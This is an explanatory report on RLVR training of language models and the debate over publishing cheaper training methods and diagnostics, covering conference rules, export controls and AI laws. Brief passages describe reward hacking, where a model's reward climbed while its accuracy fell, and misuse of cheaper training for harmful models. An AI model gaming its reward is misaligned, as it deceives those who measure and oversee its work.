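# Whether to publish cheaper reinforcement learning methods and research on training dynamics

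## Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, training diagnostics and dual use

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by using a computer program to check its answers and making correct answers more likely. It suits tasks whose answers a program can check, such as arithmetic problems with known results or code that can be run against tests. AI companies and university groups use it to produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they give an answer. The training needs a lot of computing, and researchers regularly publish ways to reduce the amount required, along with studies of how a model changes during training. These papers help outside scientists reproduce and check AI work. They may also help people who want a capable model for harmful ends, so researchers disagree about whether to publish them and in what form.

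### How the training works

A language model starts out as a base model, a network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, store what it has learned. Reinforcement learning adjusts them further by rewarding some answers over others. For several years the reward usually came from a second network, the reward model, which had learned to imitate human judgements of quality. *Tulu 3* (2024), the paper that introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaced the reward model with a simple check that gave 10 points for a correct answer and none otherwise. Its training set of roughly 30,000 questions was half mathematics and half instructions with constraints that a program could test. A year later the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called RLVR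 the "de facto new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Verma (2026), in the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, divides each training step into six stages. The software draws a batch of questions. The model writes several complete answers, called rollouts, to each question. The verifier, a program that checks answers, gives each rollout a reward, commonly 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The software converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than the others for the same question. It uses the advantages to calculate how the weights should change, and then changes them. The updated model writes the next batch of answers. Each step is small because the software caps the change in any token's probability, typically at about 20% of its previous value, and many runs also penalise drift away from the starting model. These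 small changes accumulate over many steps. The best-known early run, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), used 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers.

A reward means little without something to compare it with, since a correct answer to an easy question is no achievement. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains another network about as large as the model itself to predict what reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops that network and compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. (*DeepSeekMath* still scored the answers with a reward model; the verifier came later.) The algorithm that most RLVR papers now take as their starting point was thus itself a published way to save memory and computing. Its central formula is short:

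advantage of an answer = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model answers one question four times and the verifier returns 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the four advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. The update makes the tokens of the two correct answers more likely and those of the two wrong answers less likely. If only one of the four answers is correct, it receives +1.73 and the others −0.58 each, so a rare success counts for more. These standard deviations are calculated by dividing by the number of answers, as *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) does. Software that divides by one less gets advantages of about ±0.87 instead of ±1 in the first example, which changes the size of the update but not its direction.

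Now suppose that all four answers are right. Every reward equals the mean of 1, so the top of the fraction is zero for every answer. The same happens when all four answers are wrong and the mean is 0. The standard deviation is also zero in both cases, which leaves the fraction undefined, and Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) set the advantage to zero in *Train at the Moving Edge*. The model learns nothing from the question, even though it has generated four full answers.

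Groups often give no signal because their answers are all right or all wrong. If a model gets a question right 90% of the time, a group of eight answers will be unanimous about 43% of the time. If it gets the question right 95% of the time, that rises to 66%. The rates are the same for questions it gets wrong that often. For a question the model gets right half the time, fewer than 1% of groups are unanimous. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 35% of questions gave no signal in training runs on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters (trainable numbers). Verma points out that the problem tends to grow during a run, because the model masters more questions while still failing others completely.

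### Where efficiency methods save

An efficiency method changes training to reach the same performance with less computation, data or money. The potential savings are large. Reinforcement learning in *Tulu 3* used 8 graphics processors for 65 hours to train the smallest model (8 billion parameters) and 256 processors for 46 hours to train the largest (405 billion). Most of the time in a typical run is spent generating answers, because the model produces them one token at a time. Generation took 154 hours of a 198-hour run that Wu and colleagues used for comparison.

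The most direct way to save compute is to train on fewer questions. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reported that RLVR on a single question could match RLVR on thousands. Choosing better questions also helps. Wu and colleagues used the model's past record and current uncertainty to pick questions of medium difficulty before generating any answers. This cut the 198-hour run to 86 hours at similar accuracy.

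Other methods keep the questions but generate fewer rollouts or train on fewer of them. Dynamic sampling, a common remedy for unanimous groups, discards those groups and draws more questions until the batch is full, which requires generating many extra answers. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) instead uses the results so far to set how many answers to generate, and needed 22% fewer rollouts than dynamic sampling on models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues generated the usual number of answers but updated the weights on only about 4.6 of every 16, and still cut total computation by about 48%.

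A run can also train fewer parameters. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) froze a model of 7 billion parameters and trained 13 numbers that steer it. This raised the model's average score on six mathematics tests from 40.3 to 50.1, compared with 55.2 when every weight was trained. The method saves memory and communication between processors, but the model must still write all its answers. Finally, a run can have fewer steps. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu et al., 2026) stopped after 15–20% of the steps and extended the trend in the weights to predict the rest of the run. On a standard mathematics test, two of the three predicted models matched the fully trained ones, and the third scored about one point lower.

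Headline savings of this kind depend on what they are compared with. The 2.3-times speed-up in the 198-hour case is relative to dynamic sampling, a compute-heavy baseline. An earlier question-selection method had already cut the same run to 112 hours, and the new method is about 1.3 times faster than that. Morris and colleagues write that training 13 parameters raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%, but their results table lists the untrained model at 88.2%, which would make the gain less than four points. All these figures come from models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, working mainly on mathematics.

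### What a training diagnostic measures

A training diagnostic is a measurement that shows what is happening to a model during training. The most basic is the average reward, which should rise. Others track the share of unanimous groups, the length of the answers, and the distance between the current model and the starting model. That distance can be measured in the weights or in the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that both change almost linearly during training. Entropy, another diagnostic, measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. When entropy falls close to zero, the model writes almost the same answer every time, and the groups become unanimous.

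Several of these measurements serve as warnings of collapse, when a run stops improving the model and starts making it worse. There is no agreed threshold for collapse. In the most common form that Verma describes, entropy drops from about 0.4 to below 0.05 and the answers become identical. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) counts a run as collapsed when answers shrink below a set length (500 tokens on one mathematics test) and accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps. In *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of models that act as agents, however, entropy stayed high while the reasoning remained fluent and varied but lost its connection to the particular task. Only a measure of how closely the reasoning matched its input gave early warning.

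Model developers want diagnostics because a failed run wastes money, and so does stopping a healthy one by mistake. Verma nearly stopped a healthy run while training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. 70% of the steps showed zero reward, and Verma had already written the order to end the run. Those steps turned out to be ones where every answer in the group was wrong, and the model was learning steadily from the rest.

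Safety assessors also worry that a rising reward can conceal a deteriorating model. In another of Verma's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A model can learn to satisfy the reward without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking, and only a separate test will expose it. Other changes do not affect the reward at all. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of one 32-billion-parameter model on factual questions. The ordinary version left 2,492 questions unanswered and the version with reinforcement learning left 63, yet accuracy on the questions that both attempted stayed at about 17%. Reinforcement learning is not the only possible cause, because a version trained only to imitate worked examples of reasoning left 76 unanswered. The paper recommends tracking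 refusals, entropy and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) alongside the score, and considering an early stop if calibration worsens while the reward still rises.

The two groups therefore want many of the same diagnostics. These diagnostics can also help make training cheaper. For example, Wu and colleagues' rule for selecting questions uses two ordinary ones, unanimous groups and entropy.

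### Dual use, uplift and information hazards

RLVR methods are dual-use, meaning that they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The same update rule works for questions about school mathematics and questions about software flaws, as long as someone can write a verifier for them. A person with harmful aims also does not need to build a base model, because anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further.

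Uplift is what someone can do with a method or model beyond what they could do without it, so it depends on the person as well as the method. If a new method cuts a training run from 2,000 processor-hours to 1,000, a group with 1,000 hours can train a model that was previously out of its reach. A group with 100 hours still can't train the model, and a group with 50,000 could have trained it anyway and only saves money. If an equally capable model is already free to download, the uplift may be close to zero for all three groups.

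An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. In science, the replication that makes a published method trustworthy also removes a malicious reader's doubt about whether the method is worth the effort. Even without detailed instructions, news that something is possible may be enough to prompt a competent group to look for it.

### What researchers can disclose separately

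A piece of training research has at least five parts, and its authors can decide separately whether to publish each one. The 13-parameter experiment illustrates how much these parts differ.

| Part | In the 13-parameter experiment | What a recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Training 13 numbers yields about two-thirds of the gain from training every weight | Learn that it is possible and look for a way to do it |
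| Method | The formula that turns a few trained numbers into a change across the whole model | Write a working version, with some effort |
| Code | The modified training program | Run the method at once, or search it for errors |
| Data | Mathematics questions with their answers | Repeat the training, or test whether the model had seen the questions before |
| Weights | 26 bytes, for use with a public model and the fixed matrices in the method | Use the trained model without training anything |

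Researchers can also decide separately whether to release code, training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at particular steps. *Tina* (Wang, Asilis et al., 2025) released all three. Logs let outsiders inspect a run's diagnostics without paying to repeat it, and checkpoints let them take measurements that the original researchers did not think of.

However, these divisions do not always hold. Wei and colleagues' method finds the main direction in which the weights move, fits a straight line to the movement and extends the line. A reader who learns that the weights move steadily in one direction already has most of the method. Learning only that 13 parameters are enough, by contrast, leaves the reader with substantial work to do.

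Supporters of open publication would release everything. They argue that outsiders can check only what they can see and that capable groups will find the methods anyway. Supporters of withholding would keep the more powerful methods private, some to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities and some to protect a commercial lead. Others would publish findings and diagnostics but share the methods and code that make training cheaper only with trusted assessors.

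## What conferences and laws now require of such papers

Neither the main machine-learning conferences nor the AI laws of the European Union and California stop researchers from publishing a cheaper way to run RLVR. The conferences expect a paper to explain a new algorithm well enough for others to reproduce it, but they do not expect it to mention that the algorithm could make harmful training cheaper. The laws require developers of large models to document their work, though much of that documentation goes only to the authorities. United States export rules can restrict the transfer of a method that a company keeps private. Once the company publishes the method, the rules no longer apply, with narrow exceptions.

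RLVR papers usually appear online as preprints before any conference has reviewed them, which the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) explicitly allows. Rejecting a paper on ethical grounds would keep it out of a conference's proceedings but would not remove the preprint.

### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, requires a checklist of 16 questions with every submission. Under the 2026 guidelines, authors answer yes, no or not applicable and can add a sentence or two of explanation. The organisers reject papers that lack the checklist, but a "no" or "not applicable" is not generally a reason for rejection. Reviewers see the answers, which later appear with the published paper. According to the main-track handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), authors do not need a separate section on broader impacts and may discuss possible harms anywhere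 in the paper, within the page limit.

In Question 10, on broader impacts, authors state whether they discussed potential negative effects on society, such as disinformation, surveillance or security problems, where this suits the scope of the paper. NeurIPS expects many papers to be foundational research with no particular application, but their authors should still point out any "direct path" to a harmful use. Under the guidelines, researchers who improve the quality of generative models might mention that others could use the work to make deepfakes for disinformation, but those who develop "a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks" do not need to mention that it could help people train deepfake models faster. *VI-CuRL* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models without a verifier, includes a checklist template with the same exemption.

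RLVR efficiency methods fit this exemption closely. GRPO and its cheaper variants are general algorithms for updating a network, and the worry is that somebody will use them to train a harmful model faster. The exemption is less clear when the experiments involve a risky subject. If authors tested a faster method by training a model to break into computer systems, the path to a harmful use would be direct, and they should say so. Most efficiency papers use school and competition mathematics, where no such path is visible.

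NeurIPS included the exemption in its 2022 guidelines too, but it also reminded authors that foundational research can still affect society and asked them to point out any direct path to harm, even one not specific to their work. The 2026 guidelines contain neither qualification, which gives researchers who develop general methods slightly more room to say nothing about societal impact.

Authors who identify a harm can also discuss ways to reduce it. The suggestions from NeurIPS include controlled release of models, monitoring for misuse, and "improving the efficiency and accessibility of ML". Greater efficiency saves energy and lets poorer groups take part in research that only rich companies could otherwise afford. It does not reduce misuse, because it lowers the cost for everyone who can run the code. The guidelines do not distinguish misuse from the harms that efficiency reduces, so a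 paper could cite its own efficiency method as a mitigation. NeurIPS also suggests monitoring how a system learns from feedback over time, which nearly describes a training diagnostic.

Question 11 concerns safeguards and applies only when authors release models with a high risk of misuse, such as pretrained language models, or datasets scraped from the internet. Suitable safeguards include usage guidelines and limits on who can access a model. The question does not cover algorithms or training code, so authors who publish a method that halves the cost of training, and its code, can truthfully answer "not applicable" as long as they release no such model or dataset.

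Under the NeurIPS questions on reproducibility, authors whose main contribution is a new algorithm should make clear how to reproduce it. NeurIPS also encourages them to share code and data, but accepts that a company's code may be proprietary. Reviewers cannot reject a paper for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution. For a new model, authors need to provide some way to reproduce or verify the results, but they may limit access to registered users. An RLVR team can therefore withhold its code and weights. If it publishes its findings but withholds the method, it has to justify answering "no" to one of the questions that matter most to reviewers of a methods paper.

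The NeurIPS Code of Ethics is broader than the checklist. It asks authors to consider foreseeable ways people could use their technology to harm, injure or kill, including through misuse. It does not allow research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it prohibits circulating work that facilitates illegal activity. NeurIPS can reject a paper that violates the code, or revoke its publication later. A general method for cheaper training has no such goal, so these bans do not apply to it. Its authors must still consider foreseeable misuse, but they can do so through the checklist, which contains the exemption for generic algorithms.

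### The ICML impact statement

ICML requires every paper to include a statement of its ethical aspects and future societal consequences, called an impact statement, in a separate section that does not count towards the page limit. If the consequences are already well established for machine learning in general, authors can copy a sentence supplied by the conference, which mentions many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML encourages authors to consider whether their paper needs more than this, since the statement will be visible if anyone later flags the paper for ethics review. Ethics reviewers can comment on a flagged paper but cannot reject it. The program chairs, who run the selection, can reject it in extreme cases, regardless of its scientific quality.

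A separate policy, ICML's *Research Ethics*, limits what authors have to discuss. They should make a reasonable effort to identify risks that come directly from their methods or data, but they do not have to deal comprehensively with risks from general-purpose methods that other people apply in "unforeseeable or speculative ways". It is hard to tell whether this exemption covers misuse that a method makes cheaper. It is foreseeable that somebody will train an open-weight model for a harmful purpose, but researchers who publish a faster training method cannot know whether it will make any difference to that person. In practice, authors decide whether the risk is speculative.

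ICML also considers reproducibility and the easy availability of code when it selects papers. If it accepts a paper, it publishes the original submission and supplementary material, so authors who show reviewers their code must be prepared for it to become public. NeurIPS reviewers keep submitted code confidential, but authors should provide public links after acceptance. Similar expectations apply to research on language processing, where ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service shared by conferences in the field, took most of its checklist from the 2021 NeurIPS version.

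### What recent papers say about misuse

Seven papers from 2025 and 2026 show how authors respond to these rules. Because the papers came from a search rather than a random sample, they show the range of responses but not how common each one is.

Five of them aim to save computation or to make reasoning training possible where it was not before. Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *C-GRPO*, stop generating answers to a question once the answers agree closely enough, which cut rollouts by 49–70% at similar accuracy on a 7-billion-parameter model. *BroRL* (2025) broadens exploration during training to make better use of data and hardware. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) offers a way to predict when further training will bring diminishing returns. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) replaces the verifier with a critic, a model that learns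 from expert examples to judge answers. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning*, combine the weights of a reasoning model with those of its base model to get shorter answers, without using reinforcement learning.

The remaining two papers study training dynamics. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) use attention entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its attention over earlier text as it writes each token, to find which tokens keep training stable. In *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) examine a warning sign of collapse in a 30-billion-parameter model. The software that generates answers and the software that updates the weights calculate slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, and the gap can grow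 during a run.

| Paper | What it says about harm | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Fayyazi and colleagues | Efficient training could lower the cost of improving models for undesirable uses | Names cheaper misuse |
| Yu and colleagues | The checklist admits that the paper leaves out the dual-use risk of cheaper misuse | Names cheaper misuse, but only in the checklist |
| *Escaping the Verifier* | Stock wording, followed by a remark that the method may lower the barrier to training stronger models | Stock sentence with a partial admission |
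| Dong and colleagues | Stock wording after a summary of the findings | Stock sentence |
| *BroRL* | Risks come from more capable models; a lower barrier to training is a benefit | Names only benefits of lower cost |
| *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* | Organisations might spend more on computing overall and increase emissions | Names only benefits of lower cost, apart from this effect |
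| Li and colleagues | Better reasoning could serve misuse | Names misuse, but not through lower cost |

Fayyazi and colleagues give the clearest warning, but their precautions do not match it. They warn that training becomes cheaper, and say they mitigate this risk by releasing training infrastructure and evaluation scripts instead of a new unrestricted model. They also answer "not applicable" to the safeguards question because they release no new model. But the training code is what makes training cheaper, and anyone can install it with one command, under a licence that permits almost any use. The unreleased weights were trained on standard mathematics, science and programming exercises and would probably be of little use to a malicious reader.

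The size of the saving also matters, and here it is smaller than the headline suggests. On a set of school mathematics problems, the new method took 3.8 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 11.7 hours for ordinary GRPO with 32 answers per question. Ordinary GRPO with 10 answers took 4.2 hours and scored about four points lower, a difference that Fayyazi and colleagues do not treat as significant. The public code may save even less time, because in a short test its default way of recalculating when to stop generating answers took 36–47% of the training time.

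*Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) relies on similar reasoning about weights. It presents a method for combining a pool of 300 training environments into a practically unlimited supply of tasks that a program can check. The paper acknowledges that someone could adapt the method to produce training data for malicious purposes, but says that keeping the checkpoints private removes the most direct route to misuse. Withholding them does little to hinder someone who applies the method to a public base model with their own tasks, though it would be a good safeguard if the trained model were itself dangerous.

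Authors also differ on whether a lower barrier to training is good or bad. *BroRL* presents it as a way for universities and smaller organisations to contribute to advanced research. *CPPO* (2025), which made GRPO training up to 8.3 times faster on school mathematics, likewise mentions lower costs only as a benefit to society. *Escaping the Verifier* mentions the lower barrier alongside its recommendations for responsible release. The lower barrier is a more substantial concern there than in a paper that only saves computation, because the method removes the need to write a verifier and could open up tasks that RLVR cannot handle. The method is still less accurate than RLVR where a verifier exists. It scored 54.4% against RLVR's 57.7% on an arithmetic puzzle, and 57.5% against 66.2% on harder mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter model.

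Conference rules usually allow authors to leave out the risk that their methods could make misuse cheaper. NeurIPS exempts generic algorithms, and ICML supplies the wording that Dong and colleagues use almost unchanged. Readers can therefore infer little from the omission about whether authors considered the risk or how serious they think it is.

The systematic studies of impact statements predate RLVR, so they cannot show how often papers on efficiency methods mention cheaper misuse. In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos analysed a sample of statements from NeurIPS 2020, examining which consequences authors described, how specific and certain they were, and what remedies they proposed. In *AI Ethics Statements* (2022), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all papers at the same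 conference and examined how willing authors were to discuss harms alongside benefits. They concluded that such requirements need the right incentives, clear guidance and open deliberation.

### From staged release to checklists

The debate over publication norms in AI became prominent in February 2019, when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2. The company published a paper about it but withheld the full weights, the dataset and the training code, citing possible misuse such as automated disinformation. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. NeurIPS introduced compulsory impact statements the following year. Its call for papers, quoted in the forum post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, asked authors to discuss both positive and negative outcomes and allowed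 rejection on ethical grounds regardless of scientific quality. In 2021 the conference moved to a checklist, which NeurIPS (2021) presented as a way to build on the statements and better integrate them into the writing of papers. That May the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, issued six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. It urged researchers to disclose more about the possible consequences of their work and to make such discussion normal, and research leaders to review consequences earlier in a project and commend researchers who identify harmful ones. It also argued that conferences and journals should consider consequences in peer review and set up a separate process to evaluate papers by risk. The conferences have adopted these ideas only in part. They have ethics reviewers, but at ICML those reviewers only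 advise. Staged release survived mainly for models, and the Partnership's 2023 guidance also concentrated on how developers deploy models.

### US export controls

The US Department of Commerce's Export Administration Regulations are the American rules most likely to affect the transfer of a training method. They cover technology and software as well as physical goods. Sending controlled technology abroad counts as an export, and so does disclosing it to a foreign national inside the United States (a "deemed export"). Whether the sender needs a licence depends on the kind of technology, its destination, recipient and intended use.

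Published information falls outside these regulations. Under section 734.7, technology or software counts as published when its owner makes it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on an open website or presenting it at a conference that the public can attend is enough. Submitting a manuscript also qualifies if the authors intend the information to become public on acceptance. The narrow exceptions cover certain encryption software and computer files for making firearms.

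A related exemption in section 734.8 covers fundamental research before it is published. This means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The researchers must intend to publish. The exemption still applies if a sponsor reviews the manuscript to protect the sponsor's confidential information or patent rights, but not if the sponsor can forbid publication altogether.

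Under these provisions, an RLVR method can be subject to the regulations if a company keeps it secret, but not if it appears in a public preprint. A method shared only with selected assessors is treated like a secret one, because the recipients may not pass it on and the authors do not plan to publish it. If an assessor is a foreign national, the authors must check whether they need a licence to share the method. Much technology needs no licence for most destinations, so the check may involve only paperwork, but publishing the method openly is still legally simpler.

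In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that extended export controls to the weights of closed AI models trained with the most computation. The rule did not cover weights that developers had published. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

A direct ban on publishing methods would face constitutional objections in the United States, as restrictions on encryption code did in the 1990s. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), brought by a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A year earlier, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a panel of another appeals court had found that licensing rules for encryption code unconstitutionally restrained speech. That court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the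 government relaxed its rules before any final decision. These cases leave open whether the government could restrict a training method it considered exceptionally dangerous, but they suggest it would need a strong and specific justification.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models, meaning the organisations that place them on the EU market, to keep technical documentation. The European Commission has been able to fine providers that fail to comply since August 2026. Annex XI requires the documentation to describe the training methods and techniques, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model is meant to optimise. It must also record the computing resources, the training time and the known or estimated energy use. A provider that used RLVR would have to describe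 that stage of training.

The provider gives this documentation to the Commission's AI Office and national authorities on request, and they must protect trade secrets. Companies that build products on the model receive separate information about its capabilities, limits and technical requirements. The public receives only a summary of the training content and whatever else the provider chooses to publish. Article 53 therefore does little to help outside researchers reproduce a training run.

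The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter contains a standard form that marks who should receive each item. The description of the training process goes to the authorities but not to the companies that build on the model. It has to cover only the main stages in general terms, with far less detail than someone would need to reproduce the training. The code encourages but does not oblige signatories to consider making some of the documentation public. For the most capable models, a separate chapter on safety and security requires detailed reports to the AI Office. It also calls for public summaries where these are necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, though companies can remove sensitive commercial information from them.

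Many RLVR researchers have no duties under Article 53. The Act excludes models that exist solely for scientific research and development, and it generally does not apply to research on a model before it reaches the market. A group that further trains somebody else's model usually becomes a provider only if it uses a lot of compute relative to the original training, so a run that uses little compute is unlikely to make it one. Providers that release a model under a free and open licence are also exempt from much of the documentation if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on use. This exemption does not cover models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. It also does not require providers to explain how they trained the model, so an open-weight developer can keep an efficient training method secret and still use the exemption.

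### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with the most computing power, including power used for later reinforcement learning. Before deploying a new model, a developer must publish a report on its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased weights from theft. The law has no comparable requirement that they describe or protect their training methods.

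A developer may redact these public documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. A company that mentioned an unpublished RLVR method in its framework could therefore remove the details as a trade secret. The large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state can keep these summaries confidential.

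SB 53 requires some disclosure and leaves developers free to publish more. A university group that trains a small model on mathematics has no duties under the law because it uses far less computing power than the law's threshold. Researchers at large companies are more immediately restricted by their employment contracts, which can require them to get the employer's approval before publishing anything.

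## The case for publishing training methods openly

University researchers routinely publish new training methods, but the largest AI companies have become more secretive. *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes corporate laboratories as becoming more closed and calls on universities to continue open science. Supporters of open publication worry about whether anyone can trust the results, who can take part in the research and who controls what it produces. Some also argue that openness makes AI safer.

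### Checking a claim by repeating the training

An outsider who downloads a model's weights can measure how well the model performs but cannot tell why. If a company credits a higher score to a new RLVR method, the improvement might instead come from better training questions, a longer run, luck, or test questions that leaked into the training data. To find out, an outsider has to train the same base model with and without the method and keep everything else the same. That requires the method, the data and usually the code.

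Results in other fields can be easier to check. In *Frontier models, transparency and trust; a new golden age in research…for some?*, Hammersley (2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Fable 5 model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous open problem. Alpöge announced it in a social media post, and other mathematicians soon confirmed it. They could do the calculation themselves without knowing how the model had found the counterexample, whereas checking a claim about a training method requires knowing the method.

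John Ioannidis, a Stanford scientist who studies research practices, asks how anyone can know that AI companies' claims are true and reproducible without published research. He and his colleagues looked for papers led by researchers at 317 private AI companies, each worth more than $1 billion. More than half of the companies had never led a paper or preprint, according to *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Ioannidis raised a similar concern in 2015 about Theranos, the blood-testing company later exposed for fraud.

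The study did not count blog posts and technical reports, which AI companies often use to release models, code and data. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, argues that where a company publishes matters less than whether it releases enough for others to verify its results. This standard suits RLVR well, because a technical report with working code is more useful to someone repeating a training run than a journal article without code.

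Some developers meet that standard. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released *Tulu 3* with its training data, code and full recipe. In *Open Source Wins*, Cox, IBM's vice-president for AI models, writes that the company publishes how it trained its models and on what data. Cox also argues for openness on security grounds, because compromised training data can poison a model and countries that distrust one another have more reason to rely on a model if they know what went into it.

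Companies can instead invite chosen assessors to check their claims in private. Supporters of openness doubt this is enough, with some reason. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets. Assessors working under such terms may still check thoroughly, but readers cannot tell what the company made them leave out.

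### How outsiders corrected RLVR scores

Outsiders have already corrected some beliefs about how much RLVR improves mathematical reasoning. Tu and colleagues retested seven published models and compared the new scores with those the developers had reported. They used the same verifier, family of prompts and limits on generating answers for every model, and averaged 32 attempts at each question. The table shows the results on AIME-24, a set of 30 questions from an American mathematics competition.

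| Model | Reported score (%) | Score under uniform conditions (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | 46.7 | 30.9 | −15.8 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | 39.3 | 31.5 | −7.9 |
| Polaris-7B-Preview | 72.6 | 66.5 | −6.1 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.1 | 38.5 | −4.6 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | 48.1 | 45.6 | −2.5 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 78.6 | 77.3 | −1.3 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 50.0 | 51.6 | +1.6 |

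Six of the seven scores fell. Open-RS3's reported score corresponds to 14 correct answers out of 30, and its new score to about nine. The smaller changes may be noise, because the random seed and generation settings can shift a score on such a short test by 3–5 points. On other tests, some models scored higher than their developers had reported. The Nemotron model gained 6.4 points on one and lost 8.7 on another. The comparison shows that RLVR scores depend heavily on how people measure them, and that a few well-known scores were much too high.

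Tu and colleagues then tested whether models had memorised the questions by showing them the first 80% of each problem and letting them continue the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the right answer for 58% of the problems in MATH-500, an older public test, but for none in AIME-2025, a newer one. A small Llama model scored 2.8% on MATH-500 and zero on AIME-2025. AIME-2025 is also much harder, which probably explains part of the contrast. However, the Qwen models had no consistent advantage at completing ordinary factual questions, so they are not simply better at guessing how a text ends. If a model has already seen a test, a higher score after RLVR may show better recall rather than better reasoning. Tu and colleagues still consider RLVR effective, but they would treat reported reasoning gains as provisional until someone has ruled out such explanations.

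This correction did not require repeating the training. Tu and colleagues worked with downloaded checkpoints and public tests, so the case supports releasing weights and evaluation details more directly than releasing training methods. Fuller disclosure would help address the study's limits. The team did not search the training data for the test questions, which would have required access to that data, so they had to infer memorisation from the models' behaviour. They also did not test whether different rewards would make a model better at judging when to decline a question, because that would have required new training runs.

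### Cheaper experiments for small groups

Supporters of openness see the cost of new training runs as a reason to publish efficiency methods in particular. A university group with one good server could repeat the reinforcement learning stage for the smallest *Tulu 3* model in under three days. The largest model would not fit in the server's memory, and even if it did, the same stage would take about 61 days. A method that halves the cost would make more models of intermediate size feasible for such a group.

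Publishing more efficient methods also makes careful work easier. Chance affects every reinforcement learning run, so a single success proves little. With a saving as large as the one Fayyazi and colleagues reported, a student with one processor could run an experiment three times in the time one run used to take.

*An open mindset* (Recht, 2025) disputes the idea that only the largest companies can do serious machine learning. Recht recalls that people heard the same claim in 2014, when Google won a leading image-recognition contest with a model called GoogLeNet. Google said it had used its own distributed computing system, but it did not release the full training details. Recht compares this with DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose January 2025 chatbot could be trained from scratch for less than $10 million.

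Even with cheaper reinforcement learning, universities still can't afford to train the most capable models. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of training a new version of such a model in the billions of dollars. A small group can study how RLVR works in a small model and hope that the findings carry over to larger ones. This lets outsiders test explanations of RLVR even when they can't reproduce a company's flagship model.

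A training method that halves computation should also save about half the electricity on the same hardware, and publishing it lets everyone make that saving, not just one organisation. Total energy use could still rise if researchers respond to the lower price by doing more than twice as many runs. The environmental argument is therefore less certain than the financial one, since a group with a fixed budget gets more research for its money whether or not total energy use falls.

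### Secrecy and the concentration of power

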